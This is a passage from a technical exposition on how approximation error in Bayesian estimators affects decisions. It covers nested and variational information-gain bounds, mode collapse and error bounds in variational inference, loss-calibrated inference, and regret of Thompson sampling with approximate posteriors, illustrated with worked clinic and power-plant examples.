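*A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) tests the nested estimator on a problem with a known answer. The problem has four unknowns with standard normal priors and four measurements, each a linear combination of the unknowns plus normal noise. The experimenter wants to learn only about the first unknown. The design is a number d between 0 and 1, and raising d strengthens the signal from the first unknown and weakens the signals from the other three. Since every distribution is normal, the information gain has an exact formula, and the best design is d ≈ 0.93. If the goal were to learn about all four unknowns together, the best design would be d = 0.

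Estimating the information gained about one unknown among several requires two inner averages, because p(y|θ, d) itself involves averaging over the three unknowns that are not of interest. Errors in this additional average push the estimate down, so the total bias can have either sign. For the plain estimator, Feng and Marzouk used 50 outer draws and 500 draws in each inner average. They repeated the estimate 2,000 times at each design, which is enough to distinguish bias from random error.

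The plain estimates were, on average, far too high at designs that concentrate the joint posterior of all four unknowns. Their average peaked at one of these designs instead of at the design that is most informative about the first unknown. Huan and colleagues reproduce the result and write that the bias "actually obscures the location of the true maximum".

Feng and Marzouk then used importance sampling for the inner draws. If these came from the posterior for each simulated outcome, the inner average would have no error. That posterior is normally unavailable, so the improved sampler approximates it. It reuses earlier draws to estimate the posterior's mean and spread, then draws new hypotheses from a heavy-tailed distribution with those values. Fewer draws are enough because they are concentrated where the posterior is. The sampler used 500 outer draws and 50 draws in each inner average,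 which requires 50,000 model evaluations per estimate, the same number as the plain sampler.

Its estimates had much less bias and variance, and their mean peaked at the correct design. Both methods used the same prior, likelihood and computing budget, so the difference in the chosen experiment came only from calculation error.

The plain estimator would also find the right design with enough inner draws, since its bias shrinks like 1/M. But Huan and colleagues warn that at any finite sample size, the estimate is generally not guaranteed to peak at the best design, even with the improved sampler. They cite a result for a related approximation that replaces a slow simulation with a faster model. The chosen designs converge to the best ones if the faster model becomes accurate uniformly over all designs. This resembles the earlier condition that errors must be small at every action.

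### Maximizing an upper or a lower bound

An experimenter can train an approximation to p(y|d) instead of estimating it from new samples for every outcome. Adam Foster and colleagues developed several such estimators in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019). The direction of their errors is known because the *KL divergence*, an asymmetric measure in nats of how far one distribution is from another, is never negative.

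Replacing p(y|d) in the formula with a learned distribution q(y) gives an upper bound on EIG(d) that is too high by the KL divergence from p(y|d) to q. Replacing the posterior in the equivalent formula E[ln p(θ|y, d) − ln p(θ)] with a learned q(θ|y) gives a lower bound that is too low by the average KL divergence from the posterior to q. The expected value of the plain nested estimator is also an upper bound.

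Let g(d) ≥ 0 be the gap between the bound and the true value, let d∗ be the best design and d̂ the chosen one. The earlier inequality, that the decision loss is at most e(â) − e(a∗), gives

- for an upper bound, a loss of at most g(d̂) − g(d∗), and hence at most g(d̂);
- for a lower bound, a loss of at most g(d∗) − g(d̂), and hence at most g(d∗).

A search that maximizes an upper bound tends to select designs where the bound is far above the true information gain, so the bound must be tight at every design the search might select. A lower bound never exceeds the true gain, and it only needs to be tight at the best design for the selected design to be nearly as informative. In practice, the experimenter estimates the bound from a finite number of draws, so sampling noise can still make the estimate for the selected design too high.

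*A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to prefer lower bounds. Improving either the approximation or the design raises a lower bound, so one gradient ascent can do both at once. With an upper bound, the experimenter would have to minimize over approximations while maximizing over designs, which is harder.

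They also show how to turn their nested upper bound into a lower bound. The upper bound fails mainly when all the inner draws miss the hypotheses that explain the outcome y. But the simulation already includes the θ that produced y. Adding this θ to the inner average makes the average too high instead of too low, so the estimate becomes a lower bound. In the example above, with 100 inner draws plus the original θ, the estimate is 0.632 for A and 0.538 for B, which is the right order.

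The lower bound can still lead the experimenter to choose the worse experiment. Suppose B's instrument works 16% of the time instead of 15%. B is then the better experiment, with an exact value of 0.671 against 0.637 for A. But the lower bound for B is 0.580, so the experimenter picks A and gives up 0.034 nats without overestimating either experiment.

The direction of the error may matter less than its size. In one benchmark in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, the design sets the sizes of the two groups in a comparison trial. At a fixed computing budget, the plain nested estimator had a typical bias of about 2.2 nats, compared with 0.27 for the learned upper bound and 0.12 for the learned lower bound. In a benchmark on consumer preferences, the typical bias was 0.03 for the learned upper bound and 0.21 for the lower bound. The same paper simulates a series of experiments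 to discover a consumer's tastes, with six numbers in each design. The learned upper bound led to informative designs throughout, while the plain nested estimator did particularly badly in the early rounds, when uncertainty was greatest.

### Searching with learned estimators

Recent methods often rely on trained approximations. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses one to choose questions for human participants in real time, because nested sampling converges more slowly. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) trains a policy to choose a sequence of experiments that maximizes a learned lower bound on expected information gain. The bound equals the true expected gain only if the learned posterior is exact.

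An imperfect estimator may still choose correctly if one option is clearly ahead. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) studies a system that decides which measurement to take next. It proves that the system makes the same choices as it would with error-free estimates, as long as the errors are small compared with the margin between the best option and the rest. The paper's general bound on the error is too loose to be much use for its own 21-class dataset, so the margins there have to be checked in practice. If designs vary continuously, there is usually no margin, because designs arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good.

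In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost to such errors. Their test problem has three unknowns, normal distributions throughout and an exact formula for the information gain. In each of five rounds, an optimizer proposed 20 designs, a network trained from scratch on 10,000 simulated samples scored each one, and the researchers simulated the experiment with the highest score. They compared the information gained with what an exact scorer would have gained by choosing from the same proposals, so their figures exclude any loss from failing to propose good designs.

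The best learned estimators lost about 0.01 nats or less over the five rounds, and the worst lost 0.17 to 0.27. For comparison, a single experiment under the starting priors gave between 0.5 and 2 nats of information. An error shared by all designs doesn't change their ranking, so the losses depended on how well each method ranked the designs. The best methods' estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 to 0.96 with the true values, and the worst methods' estimates had one of about 0.4.

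They also added artificial errors to the exact values, making them larger for designs that pointed in an arbitrary direction. The smaller of two such errors caused a loss of at most 0.008 nats, and the larger caused a loss of 0.06 to 0.07 nats. Most of the learned estimators had losses between these.

The estimator that ended up worst was one of the best at first. In one set of problems, its median loss rose from 0.008 nats in the first round to 0.157 in the fourth. Amalanshu and colleagues updated the beliefs between rounds with the exact formula, and the outcomes came from the true model, so the prior and likelihood were right in every round. The later choices were worse only because the network ranked the experiments badly.

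## Variational approximations that are close to the posterior but wrong about value

The learned bounds on information gain were off by a KL divergence, which training minimized. Variational inference also minimizes a KL divergence, between its approximation and the posterior. Even when that divergence is only 0.01 nats, the approximation can badly misestimate an action's expected value if the action's value is extremely low under some hypothesis. But if all values lie in a narrow range, a small divergence limits the error for every action, regardless of how many actions there are.

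### How variational inference works

The agent first chooses a family of distributions that are easy to work with, such as all normal distributions. It then looks for the member q that is closest to the exact posterior p, meaning the one with the smallest

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(θ) − ln p(θ)],

where θ is the unknown and E_q is an average over draws from q. The agent can't calculate p(θ) directly, because Bayes' rule requires p(D), the total probability of the data, which is a sum over every hypothesis. But for any single θ it can multiply the prior by the likelihood to get p(D, θ), and

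ln p(D) = E_q[ln p(D, θ) − ln q(θ)] + KL(q‖p).

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first term on the right lowers the divergence by the same amount. The agent can estimate this term, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO, using only draws from q, so it can minimize the divergence without computing the long sum. However, it doesn't know how small the divergence has become, because it never learns ln p(D).

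The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction used here, KL(q‖p), averages over q. A hypothesis that q leaves out adds nothing to this average, however probable it is under p, but any probability that q puts where p has almost none adds a great deal. Suppose p consists of two separate parts with weights w and 1 − w, and q copies the first part and omits the second. The divergence is −ln w, which is 0.69 nats if q omits half of the posterior and 0.01 nats if it omits 1%. The opposite direction, KL(p‖q), averages over p and is infinite if q gives zero probability to anything that is possible under p.

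Sometimes even the best member of a family has to omit part of the posterior. A common version of variational inference, called *mean-field*, treats all the unknowns as independent. Suppose a posterior over two unknowns has one cluster where both are low and another where both are high. An approximation with independent unknowns can cover both clusters only if it also gives some probability to one unknown being low and the other high. The posterior gives that combination zero probability, so the divergence is infinite, and the best approximation covers a single cluster. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove this result in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, along with a version for clusters that overlap slightly. If the unknowns are independent within each cluster, the best approximation keeps only the cluster with more posterior probability.

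A richer family may not help, because the estimate of the divergence uses q's own draws, which may never land in the part of the posterior that q misses. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) finds the same failure in families that can represent several clusters. One remedy is to start with a flattened version of the posterior and sharpen it gradually. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) shows that a suitable schedule prevents the collapse for certain mixtures of normal distributions. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that when two clusters are close together, the approximation can also get stuck between them instead of fitting one.

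### An approximation that misses 1% of the posterior

Suppose the posterior p(θ) is a mixture of N(0, 1) with weight 0.99 and N(−10,000, 1) with weight 0.01, and the approximation q(θ) is N(0, 1). Since p(θ) is at least 0.99 q(θ) at every θ, ln q(θ) − ln p(θ) never exceeds −ln 0.99, so the divergence KL(q‖p) is at most about 0.01 nats. But the exact posterior mean of θ is −100, while the mean under q is 0.

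Other normal distributions have the right mean, but their divergence from p is very large. The one that matches the posterior's mean and variance has a standard deviation of 995. Its divergence is about 500,000 nats because it spreads its probability over thousands of units where p has almost none.

The values of θ near −10,000 are *missed hypotheses*, meaning that they have non-negligible posterior probability but the approximation gives them almost none. More sampling from q won't reveal them, because even a billion draws would all land near 0. A thousand draws from the exact posterior would miss them with a probability of only about 0.00004.

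Suppose the agent chooses a stake s between 0 and some maximum S, and a stake of s is worth s(1 + θ/50). Under q the mean of θ is 0, so m(s) = s. Under the exact posterior the mean is −100, so μ(s) = −s. The agent picks the largest stake and expects to gain S, but the exact expected value is −S. The overestimate is 2S, and the decision loss is S because the best choice was to stake nothing. Raising S from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the decision loss by 100 but leaves the divergence at 0.01 nats.

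For a general action a, let A(a) be its average value when θ is near 0 and B(a) its average value when θ is near −10,000. Then m(a) = A(a) and μ(a) = 0.99·A(a) + 0.01·B(a), so

e(a) = 0.01·[A(a) − B(a)].

A search for the highest m(a) maximizes A and ignores B. This does limited harm if A and B are unrelated, because the winning action will probably have an ordinary B. But an engineer can often improve a design's normal performance by removing its protection against unlikely events. In that case, the actions with the highest A tend to have the lowest B, and the error is likely to grow as the agent searches more actions. Scoring a thousand gambles on too few draws produces similar overestimates, but the agent can reduce those by drawing more samples from the exact posterior.

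### When a small divergence controls means and variances

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations*, prove that if the divergence δ = KL(q‖p) is below 1, then

(mean of q − mean of p)² ≤ (variance of q + variance of p)·δ/(1 − δ).

In the two-part example, the variance of p is about 990,000, so the means can differ by at most 100.3. They actually differ by 100, so the theorem's bound is nearly tight. But the agent knows only the variance of q, which is 1. If it assumed that p had the same variance, it would calculate a bound of 0.14.

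The divergence doesn't control the variance itself. If q is a standard normal distribution and p is a t-distribution, which has heavier tails, p's variance can be any number of times larger than q's while the divergence stays below 0.12. A follow-up, *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020), gives pairs of distributions with a divergence below 0.3 whose means differ by any chosen number of q's standard deviations. Even two normal distributions can have means 148 of q's standard deviations apart when the divergence is 5 nats. In that case, p is also 148 times as wide as q, so the error is only about one standard deviation of the exact posterior, but Huggins and colleagues consider even that enough to change practical decisions. They report that divergences in practice easily range from 1 to nearly 500 nats.

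They recommend the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn q into p. In the example it is 100, because 1% of the probability has to move 10,000 units. If the value of an action changes by at most L for each unit of θ, the error at that action is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. A stake of s changes in value by s/50 per unit, so its error is at most 2s, which equals the error found above. The limit applies to every action, however many the agent considers.

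The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate, so Huggins and colleagues (2020) derive an upper bound on it from quantities that the agent can estimate. The agent needs both the ELBO, which is a lower bound on ln p(D), and an upper bound on ln p(D). The gap between these bounds puts an upper limit on a divergence of p from q, and combining that limit with the spread of q gives a limit on the Wasserstein distance. The tails of q must also be heavy enough to keep the divergence finite, so Huggins and colleagues use t-distributions.

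The bound can be very loose. One test used a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, where the quantities of interest have a scale of about 10. With a suitable choice of variables, the computed bound was 15 and the actual error in the means was 0.14. In a small regression problem, with a variational family that could represent the correlation between the unknowns, the bound was 0.39 and the error was 0.01.

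A more serious problem is that the agent estimates both bounds on ln p(D) from draws of its approximation. In the two-part example, every draw from N(0, 1) lands where p(D, θ)/q(θ) is constant, so the two estimates coincide and the agent calculates a distance of zero. The theorem still holds, but an accurate estimate would require draws below about −5,000, which practically never occur. Importance sampling has the same problem. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to correct the bias of a variational posterior, but reweighting can't restore a hypothesis missing from the draws.

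### Gaussian processes and symmetric posteriors

The divergence is more informative when both distributions have a restricted shape. A *Gaussian process* is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. If each action is an input x and its value is the unknown function at x, the agent needs the posterior mean at every x. Computing this exactly from N observations takes time proportional to N³. Sparse variational methods reduce this time by summarizing the data through the function's values at far fewer inputs.

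Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, prove that if the KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats, the approximate mean at every input is within √(2·KL) exact standard deviations of the exact mean. At 0.01 nats, this is 0.14 exact standard deviations, or at most 0.16 approximate ones. The agent can therefore bound the error using the approximate standard deviation, which it knows. This works because the exact posterior at each input is also normal, so it has no distant second mode that the approximation could miss. Searching over inputs doesn't weaken the bound, but the bound allows larger errors where the function is more uncertain. For a common smooth prior and normally distributed inputs of dimension D, the number of summary values needed to keep the divergence small grows only like (log N)^D, where N is the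 number of observations.

*Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2024) proves that variational inference recovers the exact mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point and the approximating family has the same kind of symmetry, even when the approximation wrongly treats the unknowns as independent. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) extends this result to other symmetries and quantities.

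Both results assume that one approximation fits better than all others. If the two parts of the example had equal weights, the posterior would be symmetric about −5,000, but N(0, 1) and N(−10,000, 1) would fit equally well, and both would have the wrong mean. Even a correct mean is not enough when an action's value is a curved function of θ, because its expected value then depends on more than the posterior's mean.

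### The guarantee for bounded values

Many of these errors are large only because the values are. Suppose that every action has a value between 0 and 1 under every hypothesis. The *total variation distance* TV(q, p) is the largest difference in probability that q and p give to any event. The average of a value v between 0 and 1 equals the integral, for t from 0 to 1, of the probability that v exceeds t. For each t, "v exceeds t" is an event, so its probabilities under q and p differ by at most TV(q, p), and the averages differ by no more than that. Adding Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, gives

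|e(a)| ≤ TV(q, p) ≤ √(KL(q‖p)/2).

The decision loss is at most twice the largest error, so it cannot exceed 2√(KL(q‖p)/2), whether the agent compares two actions or 10^100. A thorough search can find the action with the worst error, but the bound already allows for that error.

| KL(q‖p) in nats | Limit on the error at any action | Limit on the decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
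| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

This guarantee is useful at 0.01 nats. In the two-part example, the total variation distance is only 0.01, so the loss is at most 0.02. Because no loss can exceed 1, the guarantee is uninformative at 0.5 nats or more, which includes the whole range that Huggins and colleagues describe as common in practice.

At a KL divergence of 20 nats, an approximation can be almost entirely wrong. It might copy the posterior on a set of hypotheses with a total probability of e^(−20), or about two in a billion, and give all other hypotheses zero probability. An action worth 1 on that set and 0 everywhere else would then have an expected value of 1 under the approximation, so the agent would prefer it to an action worth 0.99 under every hypothesis.

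If values span a range of W instead of 1, both limits are W times as large. For payoffs between −10,000 and 1, the limit on the error at 0.01 nats is about 700. A wider range therefore requires a smaller divergence to guarantee the same limit on the error.

The empirical distribution of a finite sample, which gives probability 1/N to each of N draws, doesn't have this protection. A continuous posterior gives the set of drawn points probability zero, while the empirical distribution gives it probability one, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, no matter how large N is.

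An agent with enough actions to choose from can run into the resulting errors. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and divide that range into a million equal intervals. For each set of 100 intervals, there is an action worth 1 if θ falls in the set and 0 otherwise, so its exact expected value is 0.0001. After any 100 draws of θ, some action's set contains every draw, so its estimated value is 1. The agent chooses that action over a safe one worth 0.5 and loses almost 0.5 in expected value.

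This requires about 10^442 actions. For smaller sets, the earlier bound that grows with the logarithm of K still limits the agent's overestimate. With values between 0 and 1 and a million actions, about 1,400 draws limit the average overestimate to 0.07, the same limit as for a variational approximation with a divergence of 0.01 nats. The agent can compensate for more actions by taking more draws. The variational limit holds for any number of actions, but if the divergence is too large, the agent needs a better approximation.

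### Fitting the approximation to the decision

An approximation can omit a great deal without affecting a particular choice, so one response is to design the approximation around that choice. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates this with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is unknown. The operator can shut the plant down at a moderate cost or keep it running, which causes a meltdown if the temperature is above a critical level. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical level, and the operator approximates it with a normal distribution.

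Minimizing KL(q‖p) produces an approximation that ignores the posterior's small peak. Minimizing KL(p‖q) produces a wider approximation with the correct mean and variance, but it still underestimates the probability of a meltdown and leads to the wrong decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose choosing q to minimize the decision loss of the action that looks best under q. Any q that leads to the right action has zero loss, even if it describes the posterior poorly.

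Calculating that loss requires the exact posterior, so their algorithm maximizes a substitute. If the utility u(θ, a) is always positive, then

ln E_p[u(θ, a)] ≥ −KL(q‖p) + E_q[ln u(θ, a)].

The algorithm alternates between improving q for the current action and improving the action for the current q. The first term on the right-hand side is the ordinary variational objective, and the second accounts for the decision.

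This substitute can still fail on a problem like the power plant. Suppose the 1% part of the two-part posterior represents a dangerous temperature. Running the plant is worth 1 in the large part and almost 0 in the small one, and shutting it down is worth 0.995 in both. The exact expected values are about 0.99 for running and 0.995 for shutting down. With normal approximations, the best available q is still N(0, 1), and the bound, converted back from logarithms, is 0.99 for running and 0.985 for shutting down. The algorithm therefore keeps the plant running, because the bound is too low for shutting down but almost exact for running, which has hardly any value in the part that q misses.

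In the paper's experiments on small artificial classification problems, the gains from calibration were slight. Decision loss was scaled so that 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst. In one setting, where the two kinds of mistake had unequal losses, calibration reduced the decision loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a general-purpose method that approximately minimizes KL(p‖q), scored 0.0011 without using those losses. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues suggested calibrating expectation propagation too, and *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) does so.

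*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) extended the variational version to continuous decisions. On data about listeners' music choices, the extended method reduced the average loss from decisions by 1 to 4%, but took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference. The paper also found that adding an arbitrary constant to every utility weakens the calibration, even though it leaves the best action unchanged, and that a large enough constant removes the calibration.

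More recent methods train on simulated or real outcomes, which can include the rare cases that q's own draws leave out. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, add the loss from acting on a forecast to the forecasting model's training objective. In an artificial problem with a two-part distribution, this corrected the weights of the parts. In a wind power problem, the improvements were mostly in rare but costly outcomes.

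Gorecki, Macke and Deistler (2023), in *Amortized Bayesian Decision Making for simulation-based models*, choose actions without approximating the posterior. They draw hypotheses from the prior, simulate data, pair each case with a random action, and train a network to predict the cost. An ideal network trained with squared error would output each action's exact expected cost. On benchmark problems where a learned posterior was poor, this method sometimes reduced the cost of decisions by almost a factor of ten. Each action was a single number, so the researchers could check a fine grid of them. With many-dimensional actions, random training examples would cover the possibilities much more thinly, and a search could reach actions for which the network had little training data.

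## Repeated choices with an approximate posterior: Thompson sampling

Most of the agents so far make a single choice. An agent that chooses repeatedly sees how each choice turns out, and those outcomes may correct errors in its approximate posterior. But the approximation also affects which actions the agent tries, and therefore which outcomes it observes.

The standard model of repeated choice is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. The agent has k actions, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with an unknown mean. At every step the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its *regret* after T steps is the expected total reward from always picking the best arm, minus the expected total reward from the arms it picked. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to T, so that the agent keeps losing the same average amount per step, and *sublinear* if the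 average loss per step shrinks to zero.

*Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over true means drawn from the agent's own prior, so if an approximate agent does worse than an exact one, the cause is calculation error.

### Drawing one hypothesis from the posterior

Suppose the clinic now treats a long series of patients and sees whether each patient on the new drug recovers. It starts from its original prior of 1/4 that the new drug works, and the recovery rates and the drugs' values (2 for the old one, 10 or −4 for the new one) are the same as before.

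The new drug's posterior mean starts at −0.5, so a clinic that maximizes the exact posterior mean gives the first patient the old drug. The clinic learns nothing about the new drug from this, so it makes the same choice for every later patient. The clinic's regret is 8 per patient if the new drug works, and 2 per patient averaged over the prior. It has this regret even though its prior and calculations are correct, because the posterior mean leaves out the value of what the clinic could learn by trying the new drug.

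*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, does explore. At each step the agent

1. draws one hypothesis from its posterior;
2. takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true;
3. observes the outcome and updates the posterior.

Thompson sampling therefore picks each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best. The clinic would start by giving the new drug to one patient in four. If nine of the first ten patients on it recovered, the probability that the drug works would rise to 0.999, and nearly every later patient would get it.

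Although Thompson sampling doesn't maximize a posterior mean, it does maximize something, namely the values under the drawn hypothesis. Let f(a) be the true value of action a and g(a) its value under the drawn hypothesis. Since â maximizes g, the regret at one step satisfies

f(a∗) − f(â) ≤ [g(â) − f(â)] + [f(a∗) − g(a∗)],

where a∗ is now the truly best action. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, uses this decomposition, which has the same form as the earlier bound on the decision loss. With an exact posterior, f and g have the same distribution given the data, so f(a∗) and g(â) have the same average. The expected regret at a step is then exactly the average of g(â) − f(â), the amount by which the drawn hypothesis overestimates the chosen action. For the clinic's first patient this is 2.6, slightly more than the 2 that the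 greedy clinic loses, but it shrinks as the posterior concentrates on the truth. If the agent draws from an approximation instead, f and g have different distributions and the argument fails.

### Alpha-divergence

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sublinear if the approximation is close to the exact posterior at every step. They measured closeness by the *α-divergence*. For an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

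D_α(p, q) = [1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx] / [α(1 − α)].

The α-divergence tends to KL(q‖p), which variational inference minimizes, as α → 0, and to KL(p‖q) as α → 1. When α ≥ 1, it grows without limit if an event's probability goes to zero under q but stays fixed under p, and when α ≤ 0, it does so if the probability goes to zero under p but stays fixed under q. When α is between 0 and 1, the divergence never exceeds 1/(α(1 − α)), so it cannot fully prevent either error.

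Phan and colleagues prove that for every α and every ε > 0, there are problems in which the α-divergence between the posterior and its approximation is at most ε at every step, but regret still grows linearly. Depending on α, the agent explores too much or too little.

### Too much exploration

Suppose the new drug works and the clinic's data have practically proved it. At each step, an approximation multiplies the exact posterior probability of "works" by 0.99 and gives the remainder to "does not work". KL(p‖q) is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But at least 1% of patients will always get the old drug, so the clinic loses at least 0.08 per patient, or 80,000 over a million patients.

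The construction by Phan and colleagues generalizes this to any α above 0. For two arms, it divides the probability of every hypothesis that favors the better arm by some r > 1 and moves the removed probability to the hypotheses that favor the worse arm. At α = 1 the divergence is at most ln r, and the agent picks the worse arm with probability at least 1 − 1/r. An error of ε can therefore cause an expected regret of 1 − e^(−ε) times the difference between the arms' mean rewards at every step.

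More data can't help, because the exact posterior is already right and the approximation distorts it again each time. Even if the agent uses the approximation for only a tenth of its steps and acts optimally in the rest, its regret still grows linearly.

A limit on KL(q‖p) would eventually rule out this approximation, but the divergence grows slowly. When the exact probability of "does not work" has fallen to one in ten billion, an approximation that still gives it 1% has a divergence of only 0.17 nats.

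### Too little exploration

For α below 1, an approximation can instead drop the hypotheses that favor the better arm. Suppose the clinic's approximation gives "works" zero probability. KL(q‖p) is then −ln(3/4), or 0.29 nats. The clinic always uses the old drug and learns nothing about the new one, so the exact posterior probability of "works" stays at 1/4 and the divergence stays at 0.29 nats. If the new drug works, the clinic loses 8 per patient.

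By the measures used for single choices, this approximation does no harm. The old drug's estimated value is exact, so the overestimate is zero. The decision loss is also zero, because the old drug has the higher mean under the exact posterior. The only harm is that the clinic learns less, which those measures don't count.

The general proof requires the worse arm's mean to be independent of the difference between the two arms, so that pulling the worse arm gives no information about which is better. Phan and colleagues point out that the agent never collects the data that would make the posterior concentrate on the truth. If the posterior did concentrate there, a limit on KL(q‖p) would force the approximation to do the same, which is why, as they note, one might expect sublinear regret.

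The smaller the allowed error, the more strongly the prior must favor the worse arm before the approximation can drop the better one. With an error of 0.01 nats, the worse arm must have a probability of at least 0.99. Phan and colleagues suggest that regret might be sublinear when the error is below the threshold set by the prior. In the clinic, however, bad luck can lower that threshold. Suppose the approximation is exact until it can drop "works" with an error of no more than 0.01 nats. If the first two patients on the new drug fail to recover, the probability that it works falls to 0.007, and the approximation drops "works" for good. When the drug does work, this happens with probability 1%. Each patient from then on adds 8 to the regret, so the expected regret is linear.

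### The two-armed simulation

Phan and colleagues simulated both kinds of error with two arms whose rewards had means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior favored the worse arm, with a mean of 0.9 for that arm and 0.1 for the better one, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One approximation multiplied the posterior covariance by 4.5², which made it too wide, and the other multiplied it by 0.3², which made it too narrow. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, both approximations had higher average regret than exact Thompson sampling.

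At the first step, exact sampling picks the better arm with probability 0.13, the wide approximation with probability 0.40 and the narrow one with probability 0.00008. After many pulls of the worse arm, the agent's posterior for that arm's mean is concentrated near 0.5. Exact sampling would then pick the better arm about once in five steps, and the narrow approximation about once in 260. In most runs of 100 steps, the narrow approximation never picks the better arm.

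Phan and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from the agent's choices or from the data those choices produced. When the agent chose arms with the narrow approximation but used data collected under exact sampling, its regret fell significantly. When it chose arms with exact sampling but used data collected under the narrow approximation, it did almost as badly as with the approximation alone. Exchanging data made little difference for the wide approximation, under which the agent had already learned from its own choices which arm was better.

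The errors in this simulation were not small. KL(p‖q) was about 2 nats for the wide approximation, and KL(q‖p) was about 1.5 nats for the narrow one. Neither approximation would produce linear regret in a long enough run, because both keep trying each arm and become more concentrated as the exact posterior does. The linear-regret theorems rely on approximations constructed to fail. Phan and colleagues show that keeping one α-divergence small is not enough to guarantee low regret, but they caution that low regret is still possible.

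### Forced exploration

To correct an approximation that explores too little, Phan and colleagues propose making the agent choose an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t at step t. This probability must fall to zero, so that the random choices reduce the average reward only slightly, but its sum over all steps must be infinite, so that the agent keeps trying every arm. For example, p_t = 1/t meets both conditions.

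They prove that this gives sublinear regret if the approximation's α-divergence stays below a constant, even a large one, for an α of 0 or less. The random choices make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. The approximation must then concentrate there too, because its divergence would exceed the limit if it kept giving a fixed probability to an arm that the posterior has almost ruled out. The theorem requires some conditions on the prior and the rewards, which hold, for example, if both are normal, the prior treats the arms as independent and the reward variance is known. It doesn't give a rate at which the average regret approaches zero.

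Forced exploration does not fix the problem when the approximation's error is bounded only in an α-divergence with α > 0. It provides more data, but an approximation that explores too much may ignore that data.

In the two-armed simulation, forced exploration at a rate of 1/t reduced the narrow approximation's regret but not the wide one's. Forced exploration also helped in a test with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, both for mean-field variational inference and for *ensemble sampling*. Ensemble sampling keeps several models fitted to differently perturbed data and, at each step, picks one at random and takes that model's best action.

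Regret depends heavily on the number of models. In a *linear bandit*, each action has d features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves that with a number of models proportional to d·log T, the regret bound grows at the same rate as Thompson sampling's. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduce this number to about d·log d + d·log log T by redrawing the perturbations whenever the data have changed enough. They also cite a proof that using d/2 models or fewer can lead to regret that grows linearly with T. Phan and colleagues used only five models for a bandit with 50 unrelated arms, which is a linear bandit with d = 50.

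### Bounding two divergences at once

Another approach is to require more of the approximation. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, study arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and assume that two α-divergences stay below a constant, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0. The first limit stops the approximation from giving too little probability to plausible hypotheses, and the second stops it from giving too much to hypotheses that the data have ruled out. Regret then grows like log T, the best possible rate, however large the constant is. The proof is for a rule that picks the arm with the highest upper quantile, not for Thompson sampling.

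In *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) extend the idea to Thompson sampling in linear bandits. If both divergences stay below any finite constant, regret is at most of order d^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithms, the same rate as their bound for exact sampling. They also prove that bounding only one divergence, with α above 0, can still allow linear regret.

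The size of the error affects the constants in the bound, including 1/κ, where κ is the probability that a draw is optimistic by a certain amount. For an exact normal distribution, 1/κ is 6.3. If the divergence at α = 2 can be as high as 1, the bound uses 119 instead.

A finite error can also be so large that the guarantee is useless. The earlier normal approximation that missed 1% of the posterior has a KL(q‖p) of only 0.01 nats, but its divergence at α = 2 is roughly e^(100,000,000). An agent that minimizes KL(q‖p) might therefore have an enormous α = 2 divergence without detecting it.

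Huang and colleagues ran experiments with 10 arms, up to 20 features and up to 1,000 steps. An approximation to the matrix calculations that took less computation performed about as well as the exact version.

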